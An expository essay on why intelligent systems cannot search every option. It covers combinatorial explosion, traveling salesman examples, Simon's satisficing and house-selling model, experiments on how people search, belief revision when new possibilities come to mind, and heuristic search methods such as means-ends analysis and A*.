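# Why intelligent systems cannot consider every option: the limits on search and how they shape decisions

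## What a search space is and how fast it grows

In computer science, psychology and parts of biology, "search" means looking through the possible solutions to a problem for one that meets a requirement. A navigation program searches for a short route, a chess player for a strong move, and a mathematician for a proof. The number of possible solutions usually grows so quickly with the size of the problem that no person, animal or machine could check them all. In 1955 the economist and political scientist Herbert Simon based a theory of human choice on this limit. Since then, computer scientists, physicists, biologists and psychologists have explained much of where the limit comes from and how real systems cope with it.

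### The parts of a search

Suppose a driver has to deliver parcels to nine addresses, starting and ending at a depot, and wants the shortest route. Each order in which she could visit the addresses is an *option*, and all the orders together make up the *search space*, the set of all candidate solutions. Before setting off, she sketches perhaps four of these orders on a map, and those four are her *considered set*. An *exhaustive search* would examine every order.

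Her planning has two parts. A *generator* produces candidates, in some order and with some preference; she usually draws a rough loop and then swaps a stop or two. An *evaluator* tests or scores each candidate; she adds up the miles. The division goes back to Newell and Simon's *1975 ACM Turing Award Lecture* (1976), which held that stating a problem means specifying a test for solutions and a generator of possible ones. Having the test does not provide a generator whose candidates will pass it. Any beginner can generate chess moves and recognise checkmate, but no player or program of the time could directly produce a strategy that forces it.

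An evaluator that adds up the miles in one round can show the driver whether it beats a target of, say, 100 miles, but not whether it is the shortest, which depends on every other round in the space. Checking that an option is good enough therefore takes much less work than checking that it is the best. Simon's idea of *satisficing*, taking the first option found that is good enough, makes use of this difference.

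A *heuristic* is a rule or estimate that directs or shortens a search without guaranteeing the best result. With the rule "go to the nearest unvisited address next", the driver can plan a complete round in a minute, but it may send her back across town late in the day for a house she skipped. Such a rule creates a *search bias*, a systematic preference for examining some candidates before others or instead of them. This bias is not in itself a flaw. If only one candidate will do, a search with no preference will on average go through half the space before finding it. Newell and Simon argued that a system with limited resources should generate candidates in an order that tends to put real solutions early, and they measured its intelligence by how well it did this.

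"Bias" also has a better-known meaning that is easy to confuse with this one. In *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), Tversky and Kahneman used the word for the systematic and predictable errors people make when they use rules of thumb to estimate probabilities and quantities. For example, people take blurred outlines as a sign that something is far away, so they overestimate distances in haze and underestimate them on a clear day. These estimates are biased in this sense because they differ from the true distance in a predictable direction.

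Machine learning uses the word "bias" in a different sense. In 1980 Tom Mitchell defined it as any basis for preferring one generalisation to another beyond its consistency with the examples. Gordon and desJardins quote this definition and then broaden it in their work on how learning programs select biases. A learning program needs some such preference because many different rules fit any finite set of examples equally well but disagree about the next case. The LessWrong Wiki's *Inductive bias* therefore treats the preference as harmless and even necessary, and the clash with the other sense of the word as an accident of vocabulary.

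Search bias is a bias in Mitchell's sense. A driver who considers only rounds that leave town by the north side has a search bias. If she also believes that the ring road is shorter than it is, because traffic moves fast there, she has made an error of judgement. Her search bias may make her drive farther than necessary, if the best round leaves and returns by the south, or it may make no difference. She would have to measure the rounds to find out.

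### Trees and exponents

Many choices unfold step by step, and a *search tree* is the usual way to picture them. The starting situation is the root, each available continuation is a branch, and each complete sequence of steps ends in a leaf. Let the *branching factor* *b* be the number of continuations at each step, and the depth *d* the number of steps. After one step there are *b* possibilities. Each of them has *b* continuations, so there are *b* × *b* = *b*² possibilities after two steps and *b*^*d* leaves after *d* steps.

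A program that builds the whole tree must also generate every position between the start and the last level. Russell and Norvig, in *Solving Problems by Searching*, a chapter of their standard textbook on artificial intelligence, give the total as *b* + *b*² + … + *b*^*d*. With ten options at each position (*b* = 10) and five steps (*d* = 5), that is 111,110 positions, of which 100,000 are on the last level. The last level therefore takes nearly all the work, and searching one step further multiplies the total by about ten. Computer scientists call this growth the *combinatorial explosion*.

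Russell and Norvig also estimate search times for a program that generates a million positions a second, with ten continuations from each. It reaches depth 6 in about a second, depth 10 in three hours, depth 12 in 13 days, and depth 16 in about 350 years. If the program stores every position at 1,000 bytes each, it runs out of memory before it runs out of time, because depth 12 requires a petabyte (a million gigabytes). It can save memory by following one line to its end, then backing up and trying the next, storing only the current line and the untried branches beside it. At depth 16, this reduces the memory needed from ten exabytes to 156 kilobytes, but the search still takes about 350 years. The search space grows even faster in chess, where a typical position allows more than thirty legal moves.

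Exponential growth is usually compared with *polynomial* growth. A method runs in polynomial time if its running time grows at most in proportion to *n*^*k*, where *n* is the size of the problem and *k* is a fixed number. The mathematician Jack Edmonds called such methods "good" in the 1960s. In exponential growth, *n* is in the exponent, as in 2^*n*. *In Pursuit of the Traveling Salesman* (Cook, 2012) compares *n*³ with 2^*n* on a computer that performs a billion operations a second. At *n* = 10, both take a millionth of a second. At *n* = 50, *n*³ takes a ten-thousandth of a second and 2^*n* takes 13 days. At *n* = 100, *n*³ takes a thousandth of a second and 2^*n* takes 40 trillion years.

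Faster hardware helps polynomial methods much more than exponential ones. On a machine a thousand times faster, an *n*³ method can handle problems ten times as large in the same time, while a 2^*n* method can handle problems only about ten units larger, such as 60 instead of 50. Edmonds's line between the two is rough, though. Cook points out that *n*^1000 counts as polynomial but would be useless for a hundred cities. In practice, researchers who find a polynomial method usually get the exponent *k* down to between 2 and 4.

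### A round trip through *n* cities

The driver's problem is an instance of the traveling salesman problem, in which the goal is to find the shortest round trip that visits each of *n* cities once. Counting the possible trips takes three steps.

1. A round trip has no natural first city, so fix one, here the depot.
2. There are then *n* − 1 choices for the next stop, *n* − 2 for the one after, and so on down to 1. Multiplying them gives (*n* − 1)!, read "*n* minus one factorial".
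3. If every road is equally long in both directions, each trip and its reverse have the same length, so half of these orders are duplicates. That leaves (*n* − 1)!/2.

This is a search tree whose branching factor shrinks by one at every step, but it still outgrows any tree with a fixed branching factor once *n* is large enough. With the depot and nine addresses, *n* is 10 and the driver has 9!/2 = 181,440 routes to choose from. The table extends the calculation to larger *n*, assuming first a machine that checks a billion routes a second, then one a thousand times faster.

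| Cities | Routes | At a billion a second | A thousand times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 181,440 | 0.2 milliseconds | 0.2 microseconds |
| 15 | 4.4 × 10^10 | 44 seconds | 0.04 seconds |
| 20 | 6 × 10^16 | 2 years | 17 hours |
| 22 | 2.6 × 10^19 | 800 years | 10 months |
| 23 | 5.6 × 10^20 | 18,000 years | 18 years |
| 25 | 3 × 10^23 | 10 million years | 10,000 years |

Within two years, the first machine can check every route through 20 cities, and the second can do so for 22. Within one day, the limits are 17 and 20. The second machine is a thousand times faster but can handle only two or three more cities, because each added city multiplies the number of possible routes by roughly twenty.

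In 1962 Procter & Gamble offered $10,000 for the shortest round trip through 33 American locations. Cook gives the number of possible routes as 32!/2, or about 1.3 × 10^35, and imagines checking them on the fastest supercomputer of 2009 at one arithmetic operation per route. This understates the work, since adding up the length of one route takes about thirty operations. Even at that rate, checking every route would take almost three trillion years, about two hundred times the age of the universe. (Cook's book prints 28 trillion, apparently by mistake.)

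Several contestants nevertheless found the shortest route. Two of them, the mathematicians Robert Karg and Gerald Thompson, used a hit-or-miss heuristic. Nobody in 1962 could prove that the route was the shortest, though Cook reports that computers now do this easily. The size of a search space determines how much work an exhaustive search takes, but a cleverer method may need less. Karl Menger, who brought the problem to mathematicians' attention in 1930, wrote that finitely many trials would solve it, but that no rules needing fewer trials were known. One such rule appeared in 1962, with a running time proportional to *n*² × 2^*n*. For 25 cities, that is about 21 billion steps, which would take some twenty seconds at a billion steps a second, while checking every route would take ten million years. The running time still grows exponentially, and for 50 cities the same method would need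 about ninety years.

Newspapers often miss the distinction. Cook and three colleagues quote a *Washington Post* claim that a laptop would need 1,000 years to find the best route through 22 cities, which is close to the table's figure for checking routes one by one. They reply in the University of Waterloo's *Shortest-possible walking tour to 81,998 bars in South Korea* (2025) with a walking tour of 81,998 stops and a proof that no shorter one exists for the walking times they used. The number of possible tours is roughly a 2 followed by 367,308 zeroes.

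They avoided most of that space by ruling out tours in bulk. Their program first solves a relaxed version of the problem, in which a tour may use fractions of roads, such as half of one and half of another. Every genuine tour also satisfies the relaxed rules, so the length of the best relaxed solution is a lower bound on the length of any genuine tour. The program then splits the tours into groups, such as those that use a certain road and those that do not, and calculates a lower bound for each group. If a group's bound is at least as long as the best tour found so far, the program discards the whole group without examining the tours in it. Each group is a subproblem, and the search needed 2,121 of them.

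Proving that the tour was the shortest took far longer than finding it. The University of Waterloo's *korea81998 Computation* reports that Keld Helsgaun's heuristic program had a tour within a tenth of a percent of the optimum an hour after he received the data, and found the optimal one the next day. The whole project took three months and about 44 years of processor time, most of it spent on the proof. Cook's team also asks whether its methods were lucky on this map, since it cannot run enough trials to tell. The result is strong evidence that an exact method can succeed even when the search space is vast. It does not provide a method that works quickly on every map, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists, because route planning belongs to the class of problems they call NP-hard.

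### Who writes the list?

Even the size of a search space depends partly on how someone describes the problem. Russell and Norvig take the puzzle of placing eight queens on a chessboard so that none attacks another. If the solver may put each queen on any empty square, there are about 1.8 × 10^14 sequences to investigate. If she fills the columns from left to right and never uses a square already under attack, 2,057 arrangements remain. Remembering where one has been can do as much. On a grid of streets with four directions at every corner, a tree 20 steps deep has about a trillion leaves, yet these lead to only about 800 different corners. A better description does not always suffice, though. For 100 queens the same change shrinks the space from about 10^400 to about 10^52, which is still hopeless for exhaustive search. (A different and quite simple method handles a million queens.)

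Considering every option also means generating each candidate and evaluating it, so the total work is the number of candidates times the work those two steps take for each one. For delivery rounds, both steps are quick, and the search is long only because there are so many candidates. In other problems, even a single candidate takes a lot of work. When a robot plans the order in which to assemble a machine, Russell and Norvig note, the difficult step is generating legal steps, because checking whether a part will still fit is a hard geometrical problem. In chess, legal moves are easy to list but hard to evaluate. Unless players follow every line to its end, they have only approximate measures of whether a move is good, and these are often wrong.

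The delivery round is also unusual in that the driver starts with a list of addresses, whereas most situations come with no such list. She could also ring a customer and postpone, hand two parcels to a colleague, or leave the van and walk the last street, but none of these options appears among her 181,440 rounds. Russell and Norvig give the example of a traveller who has to get from Arad to Bucharest. If he considered actions such as moving his left foot an inch or turning the wheel by one degree, he would probably never leave the car park. He has to decide first what counts as an action, which rules out most of what he could physically do before he has examined it.

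Some search spaces are infinite. Russell and Norvig give an example from the computer scientist Donald Knuth, who conjectured that any positive whole number can be reached from 4 by repeatedly taking factorials, taking square roots and rounding down. The route to 5 passes through a 24-digit number, and no one knows a limit on how large the intermediate numbers may have to get, so the space is infinite. A program that tried to follow one path to its end before trying another would keep taking factorials forever. Infinite spaces are common when the candidates are proofs, computer programs or circuits. Newell and Simon wrote in 1976 that a system needs a problem space before it can search one, and that how it obtains a suitable space was still a question at the frontier of research.

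Since 1955, researchers have asked whether physics, mathematics or merely slow machines prevent exhaustive search, and what cells, people and programs do instead. They have also asked how these substitutes affect decisions. That question has been the hardest to answer from the outside, because the record of a choice doesn't include options that nobody generated.

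## Choosing among the options one has thought of, from 1955

Economists of the early 1950s usually assumed that an ideal chooser had a complete list of options and unlimited skill in comparing them. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon set out how much such a chooser would have to know and proposed a simpler chooser with limits closer to those of real people. He first used the term "bounded rationality" two years later (Giarlotta and Petralia, 2024, *Simon's bounded rationality*).

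### What the classical chooser has to compute

Simon's model distinguishes the set *A* of all the alternatives open to the chooser from the set *Å* of those she considers. It also includes a set *S* of possible outcomes and a pay-off function *V* that gives each outcome a value. Each alternative *a* has a set *S*ₐ of outcomes it can lead to. In some versions the chooser also knows the probability *P*ₐ(*s*) of each outcome *s* if she picks *a*.

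A classical chooser can use these elements in three ways. If she knows exactly what each alternative will bring, she takes the one with the highest pay-off. If she knows only the probabilities, she multiplies each outcome's value by its probability, adds up the products for each alternative and takes the one with the highest total. If she has no probabilities, she can take the alternative whose worst outcome is least bad.

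The second rule soon becomes unmanageable. The delivery driver with nine addresses has 181,440 possible rounds, each with ten stretches of road. If traffic on each stretch can be light or heavy, a round has 2^10 = 1,024 possible outcomes, and the driver needs a value and a probability for each of about 186 million combinations of round and outcome. She must also be able to rank any two outcomes and foresee everything that could happen.

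Simon wrote that there was no evidence that people make such computations in choices of any complexity. He conceded that the unconscious might be better at them than introspection suggests. He based his own proposals on what he called casual empiricism, meaning everyday observation, and left it to others to find out how often people choose in the ways he proposed.

### Good enough

Simon's main simplification was to let the pay-off take only two values, 1 for satisfactory and 0 for unsatisfactory. The boundary between them is the *aspiration level*, a term psychologists had used since the 1930s. Someone selling a house might regard $15,000 as acceptable and anything less as unsatisfactory. This scale treats $25,000 and $16,000 as equally good, though any sensible seller would prefer the larger sum. Simon's defense was that offers often arrive one at a time, so the seller never has to choose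 between the two. The two-valued scale may also be a fair approximation to a finer one if each extra dollar matters less than the one before.

With this pay-off, the chooser can search in two steps. She first looks for a set of outcomes that are all satisfactory, and then for an alternative whose possible outcomes all lie in that set. She gathers information only about alternatives that seem to lead to those outcomes, so she doesn't need to know where every alternative leads. This procedure, the original form of satisficing, lets her stop as soon as one alternative passes.

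Simon thought that chess players often choose this way in the middle and end game. White picks a move that seems to lead to a clearly won position, then works through Black's replies. If one of them spoils the win, White drops the move and tries another. Simon tried this kind of procedure on two middle-game positions, looking ahead sixteen moves, eight by each player. The rules allowed about 10^24 continuations, and he needed to examine fewer than 100. He called the estimate rough and did not report how good the resulting moves were. From 1956 he and his colleagues built such selective search into computer programs.

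A choice may also involve several values with no common measure, such as the salary, climate and prestige of a job. The classical chooser has to decide how much salary a better climate is worth. A satisficer can set a separate aspiration level for each value and take a job that meets them all.

The procedure doesn't guarantee that exactly one alternative will pass. If several would, the chooser takes the first of them she examines, so the order of the search determines the choice. A house seller can see the order in which buyers turn up, but Simon admitted that he had no theory of the order in which a chess player considers moves, so he could not say which of two winning moves a player would choose.

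If no option meets the aspiration level, the chooser can lower the level or consider more options. Suppose the driver wants a round of at most 100 miles, and the shortest of the four routes she has sketched is 108. She can raise her limit to 110 or sketch a fifth route. Simon also expected easy success to raise the aspiration level or narrow the set of options considered, and he called an organism more persistent the more it relies on widening its search. He gave students and friends an exercise in which one alternative promised either a very large profit or ruin, with no way to compute the odds. Although the problem allowed only the listed alternatives, they were extremely reluctant to keep to them and tried to invent safer ones.

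### Selling a house in five days

In an appendix, Simon asked how someone selling a house could set an aspiration level rationally. Each day she sets an acceptance price and sells if an offer exceeds it. Otherwise, she sets a new price the next day. Simon proved that the best acceptance price for any day equals the amount she can expect to get if she doesn't sell that day and sets her later prices optimally. If she must sell by a certain date, she can calculate all the prices by working backwards from that date.

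Suppose she receives one offer a day for five days, every price between 0 and 1 is equally likely, and she cannot go back to an offer she has refused. Let *V*(*k*) be the price she can expect with *k* offers left.

1. With one offer left, she has to take it, so *V*(1) = 0.5.
2. With two left, she should accept the first only if it beats the 0.5 she can expect by waiting. Half the time it does, and such offers average 0.75. The other half of the time she waits and gets 0.5 on average. So *V*(2) = 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.625.
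3. With *k* + 1 left, she should accept any offer above *V*(*k*). An offer falls short with probability *V*(*k*), and she then expects *V*(*k*) from the remaining days. Otherwise she sells, at an average of (1 + *V*(*k*))/2. Adding the two cases gives *V*(*k* + 1) = (1 + *V*(*k*)²)/2.

| Day | Lowest offer she should accept | Price she can expect if still unsold that morning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.742 | 0.775 |
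| 2 | 0.695 | 0.742 |
| 3 | 0.625 | 0.695 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.625 |
| 5 | any | 0.5 |

Now suppose that she holds out for 0.7 and takes whatever offer comes on the last day. On each of the first four days she has a 30% chance of selling, at an average of 0.85. The probability that she still has the house on the fifth day is 0.7^4, or about 0.24, and she then gets 0.5 on average. Her expected price is 0.76 × 0.85 + 0.24 × 0.5 = 0.766, only about 1% below the best possible.

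She needs the probability distribution of the offers on every remaining day to work out the optimal prices, whereas the fixed rule requires only today's offer and whether today is the last day. But someone still has to choose the 0.7. A fixed level of 0.5 would earn 0.734, and one of 0.9 only 0.655. If the offers ranged from 0 to 0.6, a seller who insisted on 0.7 would refuse the first four and average 0.3, whereas a seller who knew the range could expect 0.465. Simon therefore let his uninformed seller adjust. She starts with a high price, watches the offers and moves her price up or down until she accepts one, without calculating any probabilities. He called this a "bumbling kind of rationality" and thought it good enough for a wide range of practical cases, though he did not calculate how much it would lose.

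### Watching people search

It is difficult to tell from people's final choices whether they satisfice. Caplin and Dean (2011) observe in *Search, choice, and revealed preference* that someone who takes one option over another may prefer it, or may not have known that the better one was there. A theory that allows people to overlook any option at all can accommodate any choice they make, so testing it requires some record of the search.

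Caplin, Dean and Martin (2011), in *Search and Satisficing*, obtained such a record from students at New York University. The students chose from lists of 10, 20 or 40 amounts of money, each written in words as a chain of three or seven additions and subtractions. In the first experiment, 22 students made 657 choices with no time limit and were paid the amounts they had chosen in two randomly drawn rounds. They missed the largest amount in 38% of rounds and fell short of it by an average of $3.12 a round. They missed it 7% of the time when the list had ten sums with three operations each, and 65% of the time when it had forty sums with seven.

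A second experiment, with 76 students and 1,066 rounds, recorded how their choices developed. In each round, a student could change her selection at any time during two minutes. The computer picked a moment at random, without telling her, and counted only the selection she held then. She therefore had reason to keep the best amount she had found so far selected, and each change of selection meant that she had found one that looked better.

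If students examine the sums one by one, they should switch only to larger amounts. For nearly 70% of them, more than nine in ten switches fitted this pattern, and 68 of the 76 students fitted it better than 95% of simulated students who switched at random. If they also satisfice, they should keep searching while the amount they have selected is below some fixed level and stop once it is above. Caplin and colleagues estimated this level for each type of list from the choices of those 68 students. For simple sums it was $9.54 in lists of ten and $15.54 in lists of forty, and for complicated sums it was $6.36 and $10.84. These levels correctly separated stopping from continuing in about 86% of cases for simple sums and 78% for complicated ones, compared with 50% if stopping were arbitrary. The fit is partly due to estimating the levels from the same data, but two rival explanations did much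 worse. If students searched for a fixed time, those who found a large amount early would have carried on, but they stopped quickly. If students looked at every sum and miscalculated, they should have done better than they did on long, complicated lists.

The order of search also affected the results. About half the students worked from the top of the screen to the bottom, and the lower the best amount was, the more likely they were to miss it. Reutskaja, Nagel and colleagues (2011), in *Search Dynamics in Consumer Choice under Time Pressure*, used eye tracking and likewise found that people looked more often at certain parts of a display. People chose well among the items they had seen, but they decided when to stop searching by a rule that combined satisficing with features of optimal search. Dean (2017), in *Testing the Satisficing Model Using Web Browsing Data*, proposed a stricter test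 for cases where researchers can see every item a person looks at. A satisficer should choose the last item she examined, unless she examined them all.

### Is it only optimisation with search costs?

Many economists have thought that their own theory already covers this behaviour. If searching takes effort, a person who stops at a good enough option may be maximising her pay-off after subtracting that effort. Giarlotta and Petralia trace the argument to George Stigler's 1961 work. The house sale makes it persuasive, because the optimal seller also takes the first offer above a certain level. An observer who sees only that she stopped cannot tell her from a satisficer.

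Simon had already considered this in 1955. He wrote that if the chooser could measure the cost of finding alternatives in the same units as the pay-off, one could calculate how long she should keep looking. But she usually does not know these costs, and she may not know how to weigh salary against climate either. Without those figures, she has nothing to maximise. An economist who knows them can calculate afterwards what would have been best, but that does not help her when she has to decide.

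The student experiments offer a way to test the optimising account, because it makes predictions about the stopping level. Suppose a student knows how the amounts are distributed and pays a fixed mental cost for each period of search. Caplin and colleagues prove that, with no time limit, she should stop at the level *u* at which the expected gain from examining one more sum equals what it costs:

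∫ (*z* − *u*) d*F*(*z*) = *κ*/*q*, with the integral taken over all values *z* above *u*.

Here *F* is the distribution of the amounts, *κ* is the cost of searching for one period, and *q* is the chance that one period is enough to work out a sum. The equation doesn't include the length of the list, so the level should be the same for ten sums as for forty. In the experiment without a time limit, the estimates for simple sums were $10.05 with ten sums and $16.38 with forty. For a student who values money in proportion to its amount, the equation then implies that the effort of working out a sum costs her the equivalent of about 32 cents in the short list and 6 cents in the long one, though the sums were equally complicated.

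If the students were optimising, their stopping level should also have fallen during a round of the second experiment, because further search became less and less likely to affect the payment. Caplin and colleagues found no evidence of a fall. They suggest that the students were using a rule of thumb that works adequately in many settings, as Simon had proposed. An economist could still defend the optimising account by adding other drawbacks of searching, such as the effort of thinking about when to stop. But unless someone measures these drawbacks independently, almost any stopping level would fit the account.

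How much a satisficer loses depends on what she could have known. *Satisficing* (Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs, 2022) distinguishes situations of risk, where the options, outcomes and probabilities are all known, from situations where nobody can list the outcomes or compute the best choice. Under risk, satisficing typically does worse than optimising, as in the five-day sale. In the other situations, a simple rule can do better than a complex one, and Gigerenzer has centred a research programme on this possibility.

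### When a new possibility turns up

Simon's chooser can add to the options she considers, but Simon did not explain how her beliefs should change when she does. Bayesian updating, the standard theory of belief revision, covers the opposite case, in which she learns that a possibility is false. She drops it and scales up the probabilities of the others in proportion, so the odds between them stay the same. The theory does not cover a possibility that had never occurred to her, because she had not given it a probability that she could revise.

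Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, apply the standard rule in reverse, so that when someone thinks of a new possibility, the old ones keep their odds relative to each other. Suppose the driver is stuck in traffic and puts it down to roadworks, with probability 0.75, or an accident, with probability 0.25, so the odds are 3 to 1. Then she remembers that street festivals exist. If she gives a festival a probability of 0.2, the other two share the remaining 0.8, and keeping their odds means 0.6 for roadworks and 0.2 for an accident. The rule does not specify how likely a festival is. Karni and Vierø reply that Bayesian theory does not specify what probabilities people should start from either.

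They derive the rule from preferences between acts. A *state* in their model specifies what would result from each act the chooser knows of, so two acts with two possible consequences give 2² = 4 states. Discovering a third consequence raises the number to 3² = 9. Discovering a third act instead raises it to 2³ = 8, because each old state splits in two according to what the new act would bring. The number of states grows much like the number of leaves on a search tree, and ten acts with ten possible consequences give ten billion states.

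When the decision-maker discovers a new consequence, the main assumption is that the discovery should not reverse her preference between two plans that give the same results in all the new states. Together with the usual axioms of expected utility and a stable attitude to known gambles, this assumption implies that the odds between the old states stay the same. When a new act splits each old state into a group of new states, a parallel assumption keeps the odds between the groups the same as the odds between the old states.

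People can also discover that an act they already know about can lead to a consequence they already know about. Karni and Vierø cite French doctors in Panama, who stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away. Mosquitoes that carry yellow fever bred in the bowls. The doctors knew about the bowls and the disease, but it hadn't occurred to them that one could lead to the other. Here too, the theory keeps the relative odds of the old states the same and reduces their probabilities proportionally to make room for the new states.

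Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* (2021), accept the rule under the assumptions originally made for it but deny that rationality always requires it. They describe someone wondering what film the local cinema is showing. She thinks it will be in French or German, and a thriller or a comedy, and then realises that the language could be difficult or easy. This realisation alone doesn't seem to change the odds of German against French. But if she also believes that this cinema favours films with easy language, and that comedies tend to have easier language than thrillers, she now has a reason to raise the odds of a comedy against a thriller, even though she has learned nothing about tonight's film. Steele and Stefánsson therefore restrict the rule to cases where the new possibilities are no evidence for one old possibility over another.

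Mahtani (2020) argues in *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes* that no such restriction will work, and gives two examples with the same structure. In the first, you are staying in a flat where Bob lives with his landlord, and you hear singing in the shower. You assign a probability of 0.5 each to the singer being Bob and being the landlord. Since Bob is the only tenant you know of, "a tenant is singing" also gets 0.5. Then it occurs to you that there might be another tenant. If "Bob is singing" and "a tenant is singing" must remain equally probable, you have to give zero probability to the other tenant being the singer, however plausible that is.

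The restricted rule avoids this. The new possibility is evidence for "a tenant" over "Bob", so the rule keeps only the odds between Bob and the landlord. Each of the three people could then get a probability of a third. The probability of "a tenant" would rise from a half to two thirds, which seems reasonable.

In Mahtani's second example, someone is about to toss a fair coin. You think that the tails side always shows a lion, and then learn that on some coins it shows Stonehenge. Heads corresponds to the landlord, the lion to Bob, and Stonehenge to the other tenant. The restricted rule keeps the odds between heads and the lion even, so giving Stonehenge any probability pushes heads below a half. But the coin is fair, so heads should stay at a half. Any rule that depends only on the old probabilities and on which possibilities exclude each other must treat the two cases the same way. Mahtani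 concludes that a theory must also include the attitudes people are disposed to have towards possibilities that have not yet occurred to them. For example, even before you learned about the Stonehenge coins, you would have said, if asked, that the design on the tails side has no effect on how a coin lands.

This is a serious problem for the rule as a general law, but not for every use of it. The driver in traffic can reasonably keep her 3 to 1 ratio, because festivals have nothing to do with whether roadworks are more common than accidents. But she needs that background knowledge, and the rule does not supply it.

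The proposed repairs bring in the knowledge at different points. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, has the chooser settle how the new possibility relates to the old ones before assigning it a probability. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) allow a discovery to rule out some old states. In a draft, Schipper (2025) gives the chooser several candidate sets of probabilities and more confidence in some than in others, so a discovery may lead her to abandon the set she had been using. In *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, de Canson holds that orthodox Bayesian theory can handle such discoveries without amendment.

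People often suspect that they have missed something they cannot name. Karni and Vierø (2016) model a chooser who assigns a value to consequences she cannot yet describe and a probability to discovering them. Such a chooser has a reason to keep her plans flexible. *Open-minded updatelessness*, an online essay on advanced AI systems, raises a similar worry about binding commitments. The earlier a system commits itself, the less time it has had to think, and the more likely it is to later discover a consideration that would have changed its plan.

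### Is an option that nobody has thought of an option?

Simon treated the options an agent considers as part of a larger set that exists whether or not anyone thinks about it. Many economists go further and leave out the smaller set. If they infer from sales figures that readers prefer best-sellers, they assume that those readers had all the other books to choose from too. *Options as mentalia*, a 2026 conference paper, takes the opposite view that options exist only in the mind. On this view, an option is an agent's mental representation of a possible action that she takes to be feasible for herself.

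One argument for this view is that people choose only among options they know of. Someone deciding where to take her partner for dinner is not choosing among all the restaurants in town if she has never heard of half of them. This argument alone would be compatible with Simon's picture, in which ignorance merely shortens an existing list. In the second argument, a painter deciding what to paint has no such list, because she makes up the candidates as she goes along.

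The painter's case is less decisive than it looks. One can define a search space for pictures by counting arrangements of dots. A black-and-white image of 100 by 100 dots has 2^10,000 possible arrangements, about a 1 followed by 3,010 zeroes, and they include every such picture of that size. No painter picks from that collection, so one can learn almost nothing from it about how she chooses. But one can still say that a better picture was possible, just as one can say that a shorter round was open to the driver who never thought of leaving town by the south. On the mental view, the driver passed over no option, yet she still drove the extra miles. On that view, she also has an option she cannot carry out if she plans to cross a bridge that closed this morning.

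The larger set is therefore needed to measure what a person gave up by making a choice. The mental view is more useful for explaining why an option was missing. A young person may never consider becoming a doctor because she has never come across the idea, or because she can picture it but does not believe that someone like her could do it. Telling her about medical school might help in the first case, but in the second she already knows about it and has ruled it out.

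## Selective search in problem solving and chess, from 1956

Simon's satisficer examines a handful of options, but his 1955 theory did not explain how those options come to mind. He went on to study that question by writing programs with Allen Newell and the programmer Cliff Shaw. They built the Logic Theorist, which searched for proofs in symbolic logic, and then, in about 1957, the General Problem Solver (GPS), which they designed for many kinds of problems. Each program needed a way to choose what to try next.

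### Working from the difference

The simplest method, *generate and test*, is to try one candidate after another. A program could solve 5*x* + 3 = 2*x* + 15 by substituting different numbers for *x* until both sides were equal. Newell and Simon use an equation of this form in *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, the published version of their Turing lecture, to show how much better a program can do.

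The better program compares the equation with the form of a solution, which has *x* alone on the left and a number on the right. To remove the 2*x* on the right, the program subtracts 2*x* from both sides and gets 3*x* + 3 = 15. To remove the 3 on the left, it subtracts 3 from both sides and gets 3*x* = 12. Dividing by 3 gives *x* = 4. Every operation available to the program leaves the solution unchanged. The program chooses each operation based on the remaining difference between the current equation and the desired form, which Newell and Simon call *means-ends analysis*. In this example the branching factor is one, and the search makes no errors.

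GPS applied the same idea to less orderly problems. If the operation that would reduce the difference was not yet possible, GPS treated the obstacle as a new problem and worked on it in the same way. Suppose a parcel at the depot has to go across town. A van could take it there, but the van has no fuel, so the driver must first refuel it. Many of GPS's mechanisms came from transcripts of people thinking aloud while they solved problems. The method has trouble when a solution requires a step that increases the difference. To put the last tile of a sliding puzzle in place, a player often has to move tiles that are already in the right position.

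### Conditions for intelligent search

Newell and Simon drew their *heuristic search hypothesis* from twenty years of such programs. Symbol systems are machines that build and alter structures of symbols, and Newell and Simon counted people among them. They proposed that such a system solves a problem by generating structures and modifying them step by step until one passes the test for a solution. They offered this as a generalisation from experience, comparable to the doctrine that all living things consist of cells, and expected it to hold because real systems have limited resources. No person or computer can examine each level of an exponentially growing tree in the same fixed time, however wide the level. Both can do only a little at a time, so they always have to decide what to do next.

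Selective search helps only if the system has some basis for choosing where to search. Newell and Simon named three conditions for one system to search more intelligently than another. The solutions must not be scattered at random through the space, the system must be able to detect the pattern in their arrangement, and its generator of possible solutions must be able to behave differently depending on the pattern detected.

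A lock with three dials of 100 numbers each has a million combinations. If the lock gives no sign until all three numbers are right, a thief needs about 500,000 attempts on average, whatever order he tries the combinations in. If each dial clicks at its correct number, a thief who hears the clicks can set the dials one at a time and needs to try at most 300 positions. The clicks don't help a thief who is deaf or who has to follow a fixed list of combinations. Selective search therefore requires a problem that gives clues and a searcher that can detect and act on them. The no free lunch theorems later gave the first requirement a precise mathematical form.

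### Estimating what remains

A program that searches a tree has to choose which position to continue from and what to do there. Means-ends analysis helps with the second choice. *Best-first search* makes the first by always continuing from the position that seems closest to the goal. The Logic Theorist had a rudimentary form of it in 1955, and in 1968 Peter Hart, Nils Nilsson and Bertram Raphael published its best-known version, A* (pronounced "A star").

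Pearl (1983), in *On the Discovery and Generation of Certain Heuristics*, gives the rule that A* uses to rank an unfinished path ending at *n*:

*f*(*n*) = *g*(*n*) + *h*(*n*)

Here *g* is the cost of the path so far and *h* is an estimate of the remaining cost. On a road map, *h* can be the straight-line distance to the destination. Suppose the driver has traced two routes from the depot. The first is 20 miles long so far and ends at a junction 50 miles from the destination in a straight line. The second is 30 miles long and ends at a junction 25 miles from the destination. The totals are 70 and 55, so she extends the second route, although it is already longer.

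If *h* never exceeds the true remaining distance, A* is certain to find the shortest route. Suppose it selects a complete route of 60 miles. A* always selects the route with the lowest total, so every unfinished route on its list has a total of at least 60. Those totals are never too high, so no unfinished route can be shorter than 60 miles once complete. A* can therefore stop without building the rest of the tree.

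Most problems have no map from which to read straight-line distances. Pearl asked where people find their estimates in such cases, and his main example was the 8-puzzle, in which eight numbered tiles slide around a three-by-three frame with one empty square. In the position 2 · 3 / 1 8 4 / 7 6 5, where the dot is the empty square and the slashes divide the rows, three moves are possible. The goal is 1 2 3 / 8 · 4 / 7 6 5. One popular estimate is the number of tiles out of place. Another is the sum of those tiles' distances from their goal squares, counted along rows and columns.

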